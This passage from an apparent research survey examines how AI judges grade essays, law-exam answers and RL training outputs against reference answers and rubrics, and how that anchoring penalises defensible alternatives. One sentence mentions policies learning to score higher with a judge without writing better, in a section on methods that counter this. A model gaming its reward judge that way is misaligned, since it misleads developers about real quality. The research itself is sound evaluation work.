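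With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and almost all of the increase came from the rewritten criteria. This suggests the original rubrics often penalised responses for not making a particular point. But the 44% depends on a strict checker. When three models separately checked a sample of the experts' criteria, only 24% were rejected by all three.

Five models that had met between 52% and 59% of the narrow criteria met at least 94% of the rewritten ones. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models reason better than the benchmark had suggested, but it could also mean that the new criteria are too easy. A criterion that nearly every response meets can't identify good arguments, even if it avoids penalising unusual ones.

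### Telling the judge to ignore the stance

Designers can also tell the judge to disregard its own opinion. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, did this with a GPT-4o judge that rated the logic of advice on personal dilemmas from 1 to 5. Models wrote the advice, often tailoring it to a particular user's values. The prompt tells the judge not to reward advice for being kind, cautious or conventional, and not to penalise it for being uncomfortable or unusual. Before scoring, the judge must consider whether it would give the same score if the reasoning supported a different stance.

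The judge's scores still varied with the values behind the advice. Advice tailored to personal priorities, such as achievement and power, averaged 3.68, while advice tailored to social ones, such as caring for others, averaged 3.86. The same prompting method produced both kinds. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect the judge was penalising the values. The model giving the advice may also have argued less well for priorities its training discourages.

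Ratings from 52 people given the same instructions fit the first explanation better. They rated ordinary advice 0.13 points higher than the judge did, and the most strongly personalised advice 0.47 points higher. The judge seems to have scored advice more harshly when it departed from a model's usual values. However, the strongest personalisation also involved retraining the model, which may have changed its style in ways that lowered the judge's scores. The ratings are also noisy, with a weighted kappa of 0.21 between the judge and a person and only 0.10 between two people.

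The study didn't test the judge without the instruction, so we can't tell whether the instruction reduced the bias. A similar instruction, to credit valid alternative methods, did little to help the physics judges in Yeadon and colleagues' study. An easy, direct test would be to have the same judge score equally good essays on opposite sides, with and without the instruction, and check whether the instruction narrows any gap in scores between the sides.

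### When the rubric rewards convention

Even a judge with no opinion on the question can undervalue a good argument if the rubric gives most of its points to something else. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) found signs of this with human readers. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points, half of them for expression.

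The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' 53.4, a lead of 18.35 points. The table shows the criteria that contributed most to the models' lead and the three on which the students did clearly better.

| Criterion | Models' lead in points |
|---|---|
| Spelling and related norms | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
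| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the models' lead over the students. All the models' essays got full marks for spelling from every reader, and nearly all did for register. The models would still lead by about ten points without these two criteria, partly because the readers also gave them more credit for evidence. But the total score doesn't show the students' advantage in creativity.

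Six student essays are too few to say much about students in general. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay as they scored it, so their expectations may have affected the scores.

An instruction to ignore the writer's stance wouldn't help here, since none of the criteria that produced the lead depends on which side an essay takes. Opinion and a preference for convention therefore need separate tests. Having a judge score equally good essays for opposite conclusions should reveal its opinion, and having it score the same argument in polished and in plain prose should reveal a preference for convention. Tripathi and colleagues came close to the second test when they rewrote losing answers in a more assertive or elaborate style, which changed many pairwise verdicts.

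Moving points from spelling to creativity would reduce the reward for convention, but it could also give the judge's opinion more influence. Park and Han report agreement between single readers of 0.61 on the total score, but less than 0.2 on creativity and natural phrasing, where 1 is perfect agreement. When readers agree that little, it is hard to tell whether a judge's score reflects quality or the judge's own taste.

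## Law examinations: model solutions that allow other answers

Law examiners disagree about quality too, but their grades decide who may enter the profession, so courts have had to work out what a fair mark requires. Examiners usually mark against a model solution, but many legal questions have more than one defensible answer, so an examiner can't fail a script just because it differs from the model. A judge of open-ended writing that uses a single reference but treats it as non-exhaustive would have to follow the same rule. Some legal benchmarks now instruct their judges to do this, though there is little evidence on whether the instructions work.

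### What German examiners must accept

*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes the rules for German law exams. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court gave candidates an "answer latitude", under which an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. If a candidate sues, the court reviews this point in full but mostly leaves judgments about persuasiveness and structure to the examiner.

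The latitude protects a candidate's conclusion but does not guarantee a good grade. If the promise essays were German exam scripts, an examiner could not mark essay C's conclusion as wrong, but could still give a poor grade to a weak essay that argued for the same conclusion.

Examiners also must not count one error twice. If a candidate makes a wrong decision early and then reasons correctly from it, the later steps may all look wrong compared with the model solution. German lawyers call these follow-on errors. The examiner decides how much weight to give them, but can't penalise them as new mistakes.

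These rules don't make marks consistent. Nagl reports that Hufeld (2024) had 15 or 16 examiners mark each of 15 mock-exam scripts, using the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass.

### Two prompts that are less different than they look

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 exams from 116 law courses at the University of Zurich. The benchmark includes 2,841 open questions, each with a model answer by the professor. Two team members with doctoral-level legal training wrote the judge's prompt, which they describe as respecting "legally permissible solution paths".

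The prompt allows other answers most clearly where the professor planned for them. Some model answers are only notes, with a plus sign beside each point students must affirm and a minus sign beside each point they must deny. Where both signs appear, the judge must accept legally sound arguments in either direction.

The rest of the prompt is much less tolerant. The judge must assess how well an answer aligns with the reference and assume that the reference contains everything a perfect answer needs. It should generally penalise deviations and additions "unless you are certain they are legally correct and relevant". This makes any extra content suspect, as did the explicit-guidance prompt that Shi and colleagues tested.

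One of the benchmark's questions shows how much can depend on that exception. A and B live in Switzerland and C lives in France. The three sign a contract with an arbitration clause, and B wants to start arbitration against A. The student has to say whether a Swiss statute on international cases governs the clause. According to the professor's notes, one condition is that at least one party lives abroad. If "party" means a party to the proceedings, only A and B count, and the statute doesn't apply. If it means a party to the contract, C counts too, and the condition is met.

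The notes adopt the first view, as the Swiss Federal Tribunal does, but label the point "disputed". They don't use the double sign, which would mean that the judge should accept either side. A student who argued well for the second view would therefore depend on the judge being certain that it is correct, which is hard to be on a point that lawyers dispute.

Fan and colleagues also print a judge's verdict on a model's answer to this question. The answer relied on the wrong provision and probably deserved its score of 0.2 out of 1. But the judge also dismissed another provision as irrelevant, partly because the reference didn't cite it. A judge that reasons this way would penalise a sound point the professor hadn't thought of.

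*GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 81 practice cases in German public law from an exam preparation course at the University of Passau. A model has to write a complete legal opinion on each case. The model solutions average 7,080 words, compared with about 250 in LEXam, so a good answer could differ from them at many more points.

GPBam's prompt repeats some of LEXam's instructions almost word for word. The main difference is that an answer can get full marks only if it covers every aspect of the reference in similar detail and "with the same outcome". It should also have a similar structure, and must justify any deviation by the standards the reference sets. A judge that followed this prompt could not give full marks to a defensible opinion that reached the opposite result.

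GPBam is more lenient than LEXam about additions, though. Its judge should disregard points that aren't in the reference, unless it is certain they are correct and relevant, while LEXam's judge should generally penalise them. This helps a student who adds an unnecessary point to the expected solution, but it does little for one who replaces part of that solution with another argument, because the judge would ignore the new argument and deduct marks for the missing one.

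### Agreement with human graders

*BenGER*, the benchmark whose judge scores German case solutions on ten dimensions, also gives its judge a model solution. The benchmark contains 596 exam-style cases, most from a law students' journal. The table compares the evidence for the three judges.

| | LEXam | BenGER | GPBam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with human grades | 50 | 45 | None |
| Human graders per answer | 3 | 3 | – |
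| Agreement among the graders | Average correlation 0.70, weighted kappa 0.49 | Intraclass correlation 0.63 | – |
| Judge's agreement with them | Closer than an expert to the other two on 68–74% of answers | Correlation 0.76, kappa 0.60 on pass or fail | – |

The intraclass correlation measures how consistently individual graders score the same scripts, with 1 for perfect consistency.

For LEXam, Fan and colleagues tested whether a judge could replace a human grader. They removed each of the three experts in turn, averaged the scores of the other two, and checked whether the judge or the removed expert came closer to that average. The judge came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

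This is a good result, but it is little evidence of how the judge handles alternative answers. The experts were told to score how well each answer matched the model solution, so a judge that did the same would naturally agree with them. The experts had also seen the judge's prompt. Their own instructions were more tolerant in one respect, because they told the experts not to penalise sound additions at all, while the judge had to be certain that an addition was sound. The published agreement figures don't separate answers with such additions from the rest.

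LEXam uses three models as judges and gives each answer the lowest of their three scores. Fan and colleagues found that this minimum agreed with the experts better than any single model's score did, probably because single models scored weak answers too high. But taking the minimum could penalize sound answers that are unusual. If each model independently accepted a sound but unexpected argument 80% of the time, all three would accept it only 51% of the time (0.8³). Taking the maximum score over several references makes such an argument more likely to be accepted.

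The BenGER figures come from 15 cases, each with one solution by a person, one by a person working with AI, and one by a model. The team left the case writers' grades out of the comparison because those writers knew the intended solution. The judge knew it too, so much the same concern applies to its grades.

Nagl, who also led the work on BenGER, reports that its judge disagreed with the human graders most on presentation and on results reached by different reasoning from the model solution's. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of anchoring in the grading of legal essays. But Nagl gives no figure for the disagreement and doesn't say whether the judge was too harsh or too lenient on those answers.

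### GPBam's three controls

Because GPBam has no human grades, Zubaer and colleagues checked its scale with answers whose scores they could predict. They submitted three for each case:

- the case's own model solution, which scored 100 on all 81 cases
- the model solution to a different case, which scored 0
- a copy of the case facts, which also scored 0.

The second control, a solution to another case, has the right style, structure and density of citations, so a judge that rewarded only professional legal prose would have given it a high score. The control therefore rules out an extreme form of the preference for polished prose that Park and Han saw in human readers.

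But a judge that measured only similarity to the reference would pass all three controls. Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge that these are the easy cases, since spotting a solution to the wrong case takes no legal judgment. A fourth control could test for anchoring with a second expert solution that defends a different result in the same case. If the judge gave this solution 40 points out of 100 while examiners thought it as good as the first, the judge would be too strict by most of the 60 missing points.

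The other checks also don't settle whether the judges reward quality or likeness to the reference. GPBam takes the median score of three judges, and on individual essays the rank correlation between any two of them was about 0.8. Across the 32 models that wrote opinions, a model's average score had a correlation of 0.94 with how far its citations overlapped with the reference's. Good opinions probably cite more of the right law, but a judge that rewarded likeness would also produce this correlation.

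The team also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, grade 21 of the essays with the same prompt. It ranked them much as the three judges did, but differed from them more at the upper end of the scale. Its written verdicts suggest that the three judges penalise invented provisions and reversed results too little. The stronger model is surely right about invented provisions, but a reversed result may be a mistake or a defensible alternative. Without human grades, it's hard to know whether the stronger model or the three judges treated reversed results more fairly. The stronger model may simply have been better at enforcing the demand for "the same outcome".

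### A marking scheme with more than one path

Nagl proposes a marking scheme with three main rules for how the judge should treat an answer that departs from the model solution.

1. Points go to arguments and to legal requirements the student addresses, not to bare results.
2. If another defensible decision would add or remove later steps, the scheme has a separate path for it, with its own steps and points.
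3. The judge assesses later steps against the student's own earlier decision, even if that decision was wrong.

The following exam question and its law are made up. An uncle writes to his niece that he will see her through her degree. She enrols and pays €3,000 in fees, and then he dies. What does his estate owe her?

The model solution treats the letter as a binding promise and works out the sum the uncle promised. The examiner thinks the letter is ambiguous enough to be read as containing no promise. On that reading, the niece may still recover costs she incurred only because she relied on the letter.

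A student argues well for the opposite reading. The student then wrongly adds €2,000 of rent, which the niece would have paid anyway, and arrives at €5,000 instead of €3,000. The table shows two ways of marking this answer.

| Step | Points available | Model solution only | Proposed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| States when a promise is binding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discusses the wording that suggests a promise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
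| Discusses the wording that suggests a mere hope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches a conclusion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *If binding:* works out the promised sum | 6 | 0 | Not applicable |
| *If not binding:* states which costs she can recover | 2 | – | 2 |
| *If not binding:* picks the right costs | 2 | – | 0 |
| *If not binding:* adds up the costs picked | 2 | – | 2 |
| Total out of 10 | | 3 | 8 |

Graded against the model solution alone, the student gets three points, because the conclusion is wrong and the student cannot earn the six points for the promised sum. Under the proposed scheme, the conclusion earns its point because it follows from the student's reasons. The student loses two points for counting the rent but keeps the two for adding correctly. If the student had also added wrongly, that would be a new error, and the student would lose those two points as well.

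The second path needs points of its own. In a similar example from Nagl, the first question is worth four points and the second, which arises only on one answer to the first, is worth six. A student whose defensible answer to the first question rules out the second is penalised, because they can get at most four points out of ten. Rescaling the total to four would give full marks for a much shorter answer. Nagl doesn't offer a general solution and leaves it to the examiner to give both paths comparable chances to earn points. In the table, the question about recoverable costs gives the second path that chance, but not every alternative path will raise a suitable new question.

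The scheme also guards against grading too leniently. If a student says on page one that the letter is binding and on page three that it isn't, the judge must not choose whichever path earns more marks. Taking the best match over several references would make this mistake. The judge must also quote the passage that earns each credit, and a program checks that the passage is in the answer. Nagl points out that this check has limits, since a student may state a rule only to reject it.

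Somebody still has to think of each path in advance. When an answer takes a path that the scheme doesn't include, the judge passes it to the examiner. Essay E, which argues that the dead person's heirs inherit the claim to the promise, would get a human reader instead of a low score. This is practical in an exam because German law requires an examiner to read every script anyway. It would be much harder in a benchmark or a training run with many thousands of answers.

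The complete scheme is untested, but there is some evidence that point schemes help some judges more than model solutions do. According to Nagl, the GPBam team's earlier study *GradeLegal* (2026) found that a grading scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders on German exams more than a sample solution did. Giving GPT-5 both raised weighted kappa from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law exams and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public-law exams. Giving GPT-5.1 both lowered its agreement.

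A judge with a marking scheme can also be far too lenient. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a public procurement law exam. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given the same three 8 to 37 points and failed them for fundamental errors.

### When the marking rules are silent

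Examiners can also disagree about an answer that takes a conventional approach, such as one that reaches the correct result without citing the statute that supports it. LEXam's and GPBam's prompts both call for precise citations of statutes, so their judges should deduct something, but neither prompt specifies how much. Nagl treats correct results with and without legal authority as different achievements, and examiners may reasonably differ about how much a result without authority is worth.

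A study of Thai bar exams by Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) suggests how judges grade when the rules leave such a choice open. According to Nagl, three examiners and 26 language models graded essays under the official regulation. The examiners agreed fairly well where the regulation was explicit (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less well overall (0.36). Where it gave no guidance, 22 of the 26 models gave scores that fit the majority's reading or came close to it. None reproduced the minority examiner's reading, which was also defensible.

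The examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answer, so this isn't anchoring on a reference, but it does mean that adding more judges may not help a minority view. A panel of 26 models that all agree with the majority looks very reliable, and a developer who validated it against the examiners' average score would see no problem.

### Is an instruction enough?

Telling a judge that other answers may be equally good is the easiest of the four designs to implement, since it adds only a sentence to the prompt, but the wording of that sentence matters. LEXam and GPBam both allow an exception only if the judge is certain that a departure from the model solution is correct. In their physics prompt, Yeadon and colleagues instructed the judge to give credit for a different method if it was clearly correct. German examination law requires only that an answer be defensible. A judge could easily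 recognise that essay C is defensible while doubting that its conclusion is true. Under a rule that requires certainty, C would lose marks, and so would almost any good essay on a disputed question.

Judges might ignore even a better-worded instruction. The physics judges gave false solutions too much weight despite their instruction, while the judges in *Judging Against the Reference* gave too little weight to references they disagreed with. The two results are compatible if a judge relies on the reference only when it has no firm view of its own. The prompt does not, in either case, fully control how much the reference counts. A judge told to look beyond the reference may therefore fall back on its own opinion when the question is disputed.

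Training could in principle do more than a prompt. In an early example, *JudgeLM* (2023) trained a family of judges on some examples with references and some without. This was mainly so that one judge could work in both formats, not to teach it that a good answer may differ from the reference.

The instruction would be fairly simple to test. A researcher would give the same judge the same reference, with and without the instruction, and have it grade both sound and unsound answers that depart from the reference. Both kinds are needed because the instruction could make the judge more lenient without making it better at telling good departures from bad ones. Suppose the judge rejects 40% of the sound answers and accepts 10% of the unsound ones without the instruction, and rejects 20% and accepts 30% with it. Wrong rejections have halved, but the average of the two error rates is still 25%.

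Nagl recommends similar checks before a judge is used on real scripts. A defensible alternative must keep its credit, and an answer must lose credit when its decisive reason is removed. Nagl's survey of the field, which runs to October 2026, found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested with alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

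## Rubrics as training rewards, and references hidden inside them

When rubrics supply the training reward, the judge needs one for each of many thousands of questions. Developers often have a model write these rubrics from reference answers. The judge may then still be grading against a reference it never sees, because any point the reference happened to make can become a criterion.

### From criteria to a reward

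Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward by taking the weighted share of criteria that a text meets. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the text meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward for a rubric with k criteria is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

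Suppose a model writes a rubric from the reference essay on promises to the dead. The rubric and verdicts below are made up.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the promise still binds | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that people ask for promises to settle what happens after they die | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives reasons for its main claims | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
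| Answers the strongest objection to its own position | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The sound essay C and the weak essay B tie with a reward of 0.5 each. This is also the average reward, which GRPO subtracts, so both essays get a training signal of 0.

If we replace the first criterion with a quality criterion of the same weight, "Reaches a clear conclusion that follows from its reasons", A and C meet it. B fails because it gives hardly any reasons for its conclusion, and D fails because it never settles on one. C's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The average is still 0.5, so C's training signal becomes +0.3 and B's becomes −0.3.

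C still loses two points on the second criterion, which an essay can meet only by making the reference's point. This requirement is easier to overlook because the criterion doesn't name a side. A broader version, such as "Offers a consideration that bears on whether death ends a promise", would bring C level with A at 1.0. But nearly every essay would meet it, and a criterion that every essay in a group meets has no effect on training, because it adds the same amount to each reward and subtracting the average removes that amount. Zhu and Lazar's broadened criteria for moral reasoning would have this problem as rewards, since the models met almost all of them.

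Quality criteria are also harder to judge consistently. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on single criteria by hand and agreed with about 91% of them by weight. Most disagreements were over softer criteria such as completeness and clarity, not facts or explicit constraints. Rewriting a conclusion criterion as a quality criterion may therefore reduce anchoring but make the reward noisier.

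### What the reference adds to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. In the prompt, they told the models to write 7 to 20 criteria based on the question and a reference answer, and to label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They described the reference as "not necessarily exhaustive" and told the models to use it only as guidance.

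That warning doesn't keep the reference's answer out of the rubric. One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes that recommendation an essential criterion. For training, Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, a response that recommends another dose loses 19% of its reward even if it meets every other criterion. That penalty is appropriate if only the reference's dose is safe, but not if a doctor could defend a different one.

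They used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric reward gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA over a plain score from 1 to 10. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that a judge grades against rubrics written by physicians. The gains were small compared with a score that the judge gave after reading the reference.

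In the best version, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single score from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula above. This avoids setting weights by hand but leaves any trade-offs between criteria to the judge. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference. They trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the models' HealthBench scores in percent.

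| What the judge does | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a plain score | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Scores against a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

In the first row, the judge reads the reference, while in the second, only the model that writes the rubric reads it. The reference added 7.8 points with plain scoring but only 3.9 with a rubric, perhaps because a rubric already supplies some of the same guidance. Rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8, and training the model to imitate expert answers led to 20.4.

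According to the paper, even the weakest rubric significantly outperforms the reference-guided score, but their scores of 32.0 and 31.7 are practically equal. Seemingly the same set-up also scores 35.9 in one of the paper's comparisons and 37.2 in another, so a gap of about a point may mean little.

A stronger rubric writer may partly make up for the lack of a reference. When six models wrote rubrics without a reference, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2, and those from the other five led to scores between 31.1 and 32.7. A current model would probably need a reference even less than GPT-4o did.

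Having a rubric seemed to matter more than its details. Rubrics with only the essential criteria led to a score of 34.9, compared with 37.2 for the full version. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8.

Rubrics also helped when a weaker judge gave the rewards. In a separate comparison on medical questions, the policy scored 26.7 with a rubric and 22.0 with a plain score when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores were 27.9 and 25.3. The benefit didn't shrink steadily as judge size increased, since it was only 0.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter judge but 0.8 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

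Gunjal and colleagues also tested how well judges tell good answers from bad ones. They took 3,027 answers approved by clinicians and had o3 write a worse version of each. Judges picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without, and most often when the rubric's writer had seen a reference. But that reference was presumably the approved answer, so a judge could pick it by recognising points the rubric had taken from it, and anchoring would look like accuracy. The test also included nothing like essay C, since the alternative was always a worse version of the approved answer.

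### Four rewards on the same questions

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, compared four rewards on the same training data. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about eleven weighted criteria. They then trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, four times:

- with a judge that saw no rubric or reference
- with one general rubric for all questions, covering qualities such as accuracy and clarity
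- with a judge that scored similarity to the reference answer
- with the rubric written for each question.

The benchmarks test knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), health advice, writing, and following explicit instructions on, for example, length and keywords (IFEval).

| Benchmark | No rubric or reference | General rubric | Reference answer | Question-specific rubric |
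|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.56 | 49.00 | 49.01 | 49.36 |
| GSM8K | 85.97 | 86.05 | 85.67 | 86.96 |
| HumanEval+ | 33.54 | 34.76 | 29.88 | 34.76 |
| MBPP+ | 62.16 | 61.90 | 61.40 | 63.16 |
| HealthBench | 44.43 | 45.97 | 50.13 | 41.45 |
| WritingBench | 38.84 | 39.19 | 37.12 | 38.24 |
| IFEval | 34.20 | 45.66 | 10.54 | 54.88 |
| Average | 49.53 | 51.79 | 46.25 | 52.69 |

Question-specific rubrics had the best average and the reference answer the worst, but most of the difference comes from IFEval. Without it, the four averages lie between 52.1 and 52.8, and the general rubric has the highest. Li and colleagues attribute the reference answer's much lower score on IFEval to the benchmark itself, which requires responses to satisfy explicit constraints that no single target answer captures.

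On HealthBench, the reference reward led by more than four points, well outside the margins of error. Li and colleagues suggest that good health answers share specific content, such as risks and cautions, which a strong reference captures. Question-specific rubrics came last, even though the same model had written them together with the reference answers. One printed rubric, which may help explain this, gives 10 points for identifying the virus HSV-1 and deducts 10 for omitting the distinction between the amino acids arginine and lysine. A policy that learns to include such details may learn little about giving good health advice in general.

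This conflicts with *Rubrics as Rewards*, where rubrics beat the reference-guided score on the same benchmark. In that experiment, the training questions also came from HealthBench, so their rubrics probably resembled the test rubrics. Li and colleagues' rubrics came from unrelated web documents. The two studies also used different judges and policies, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

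Of these benchmarks, WritingBench is the closest to essay marking, and the reference reward did worst on it. It scored 37.12, almost the same as a model trained only to imitate the reference answers (37.05). The general rubric did best, but it beat the reference reward by only about two points and barely differed from using no rubric.

The data also contained few questions like the one about promises. Li and colleagues told their filtering models to reject pure opinion pieces, material with disputed facts, and purely subjective questions. We can therefore learn little from their results about how a sound argument on the other side would score under a reference-derived rubric.

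### A reference made from the model's own answers

A rubric can be anchored to a single answer even when nobody supplies a reference. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes eight answers to a question, and a frozen copy of the original model combines them into one. The frozen copy then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria from the combined answer. GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against these criteria, and each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

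On HealthBench, this raised three small models' scores from 0.35 to 0.43, from 0.39 to 0.43 and from 0.29 to 0.38. For the last model, Llama 3.1 8B, Jayalath and colleagues also tried writing the rubric from the question alone, and the score was only 0.34. The combined answer therefore helped, although it contained no outside information. This comparison covers only one model.

In another test, they kept the combined answer but changed how the judge used it.

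| Reward | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric from the combined answer | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Equivalence to the combined answer | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the judge decides only whether a response is equivalent to the combined answer. Training on this reward left Llama well below its starting score of 0.29. Breaking the same answer into criteria worked much better, probably because a response could earn partial credit without matching the whole answer.

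Partial credit helps essay C only if it can meet some of the criteria. The model combines answers using a prompt to find common themes and reconcile differences, so if C were the only essay to conclude that the promise lapses, the combined answer would probably contain the other seven essays' conclusion. A rubric based on that answer could then include their conclusion as a criterion.

However, combining answers can give a different result from taking a vote. On competition mathematics problems, two models' combined answers differed from the majority on 5% to 7% of questions and were right in more than 80% of those cases. A model can sometimes identify a correct calculation in the minority, but it may not be able to do the same for a minority view on promises.

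Jayalath and colleagues also found that the policy's answers became more similar during training, until combining them added little. They treat this as a limit on further improvement. For essays, it would also give unusual arguments fewer chances to influence the rubric.

### Too generic or too specific

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) argue that if a task has many good outputs, criteria derived from one reference will be either too generic, because no single reference covers the whole range, or too specific, because they penalise good outputs that differ from the reference. The promise rubric is too specific, and broadening its second criterion makes it too generic.

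Their experiments don't test this argument directly. They trained a model to make images of people wearing chosen clothes, and the rubrics in the comparison came from a model that had no ideal image to work from, so the rubrics couldn't have been too specific to a reference. When the clothes came from product photographs, a judge counted an average of 5.60 errors per image after training with these rubrics and 5.37 after training with a plain score. When the clothes came from photographs of people wearing them, the averages were 5.53 and 5.28. This supports the claim that rubrics without a reference can be too generic, at least for images.

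Ikezogwo and colleagues also tried telling the judge to count errors silently and return only scores, which reduced the averages to 5.31 and 5.20. They recommend the method for tasks where errors are easy to find and an output without errors is good. Essays don't fit that description very well, because an essay without mistakes can still contain nothing interesting, and a judge that disagrees with C could count its conclusion as an error.

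For text, general criteria did badly in *Rubrics as Rewards* but well on writing and health in *ARES*. Criteria written by experts can also be too specific, as Zhu and Lazar found with moral dilemmas.

A direct test would start with two equally good essays that argue opposite sides of a question. A model would write one rubric from each essay, and the same judge would score both essays with both rubrics. If each essay scored much higher under its own rubric, the rubrics would still be anchoring the judge to the reference. In the promise example, the original rubric gives A 1.0 and C 0.5. If a rubric written from C reversed those scores, being the reference would earn each essay an extra 0.5, half the available reward.

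### Adding criteria during training

Policies can learn to score higher with a judge without writing better. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, try to limit this by adding criteria during training. Their method, OnlineRubrics, also gives credit for good points that the original rubric missed. In their example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide rewards only stating that limewater turns milky, so an answer gets no credit for the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

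The method starts with a rubric written by people. At each step, o3-mini compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version, either the initial model or the policy from the previous step. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria, each based, as required, on one of the two answers. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria from eight comparisons.

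Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards. The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and accuracy on GPQA. The models tested on GPQA had trained on a separate set of expert science and mathematics questions.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
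| Plain score | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Rubric written by a model | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Rubric written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| The same, plus comparisons with the initial model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| The same, plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

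The largest gain over the human-written rubric on these benchmarks was 8.6 points, on AlpacaEval. Much of it may come from longer answers, because the same model gained only 2.4 points after the benchmark adjusted for length. The human-written rubric alone raised the unadjusted win rate by 16.4 points but barely changed the length-adjusted one. Drawing criteria from a comparison of two answers worked better than drawing them from a single answer on all four measures.

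For essays, this method could reward an argument that the reference's author never considered. If the policy writes C, comparing it with A might produce a criterion such as "Explains who holds the claim that a promise creates". If this criterion were added to the original promise rubric with a weight of 3, and only C met it, C's reward would rise from 0.5 to 8/13, or 0.62, while A's would fall to 0.77 and B's to 0.38.

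C would still be behind A because the method adds criteria without removing any. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, but their proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct. This rubric wrongly requires an essay to conclude that the promise binds, and new criteria can only dilute that requirement. C's argument also can't appear in a comparison until the policy writes an essay like C.

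### Rubrics written from the task alone

A designer can avoid criteria derived from a reference by writing the rubric from the task. Rubric Curriculum RL worked without references for fiction, and *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for many kinds of writing, from academic texts to advertising.

Their rubric writer, Qwen3-32B, lists 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, merges them into 5 to 8 that don't overlap, and then describes what a text in each score range looks like. For the quality of an argument, the score might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the writer explains the connection. The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum, so a text can earn partial credit on each quality. Zhao and colleagues intend the descriptions to leave room for different arguments.

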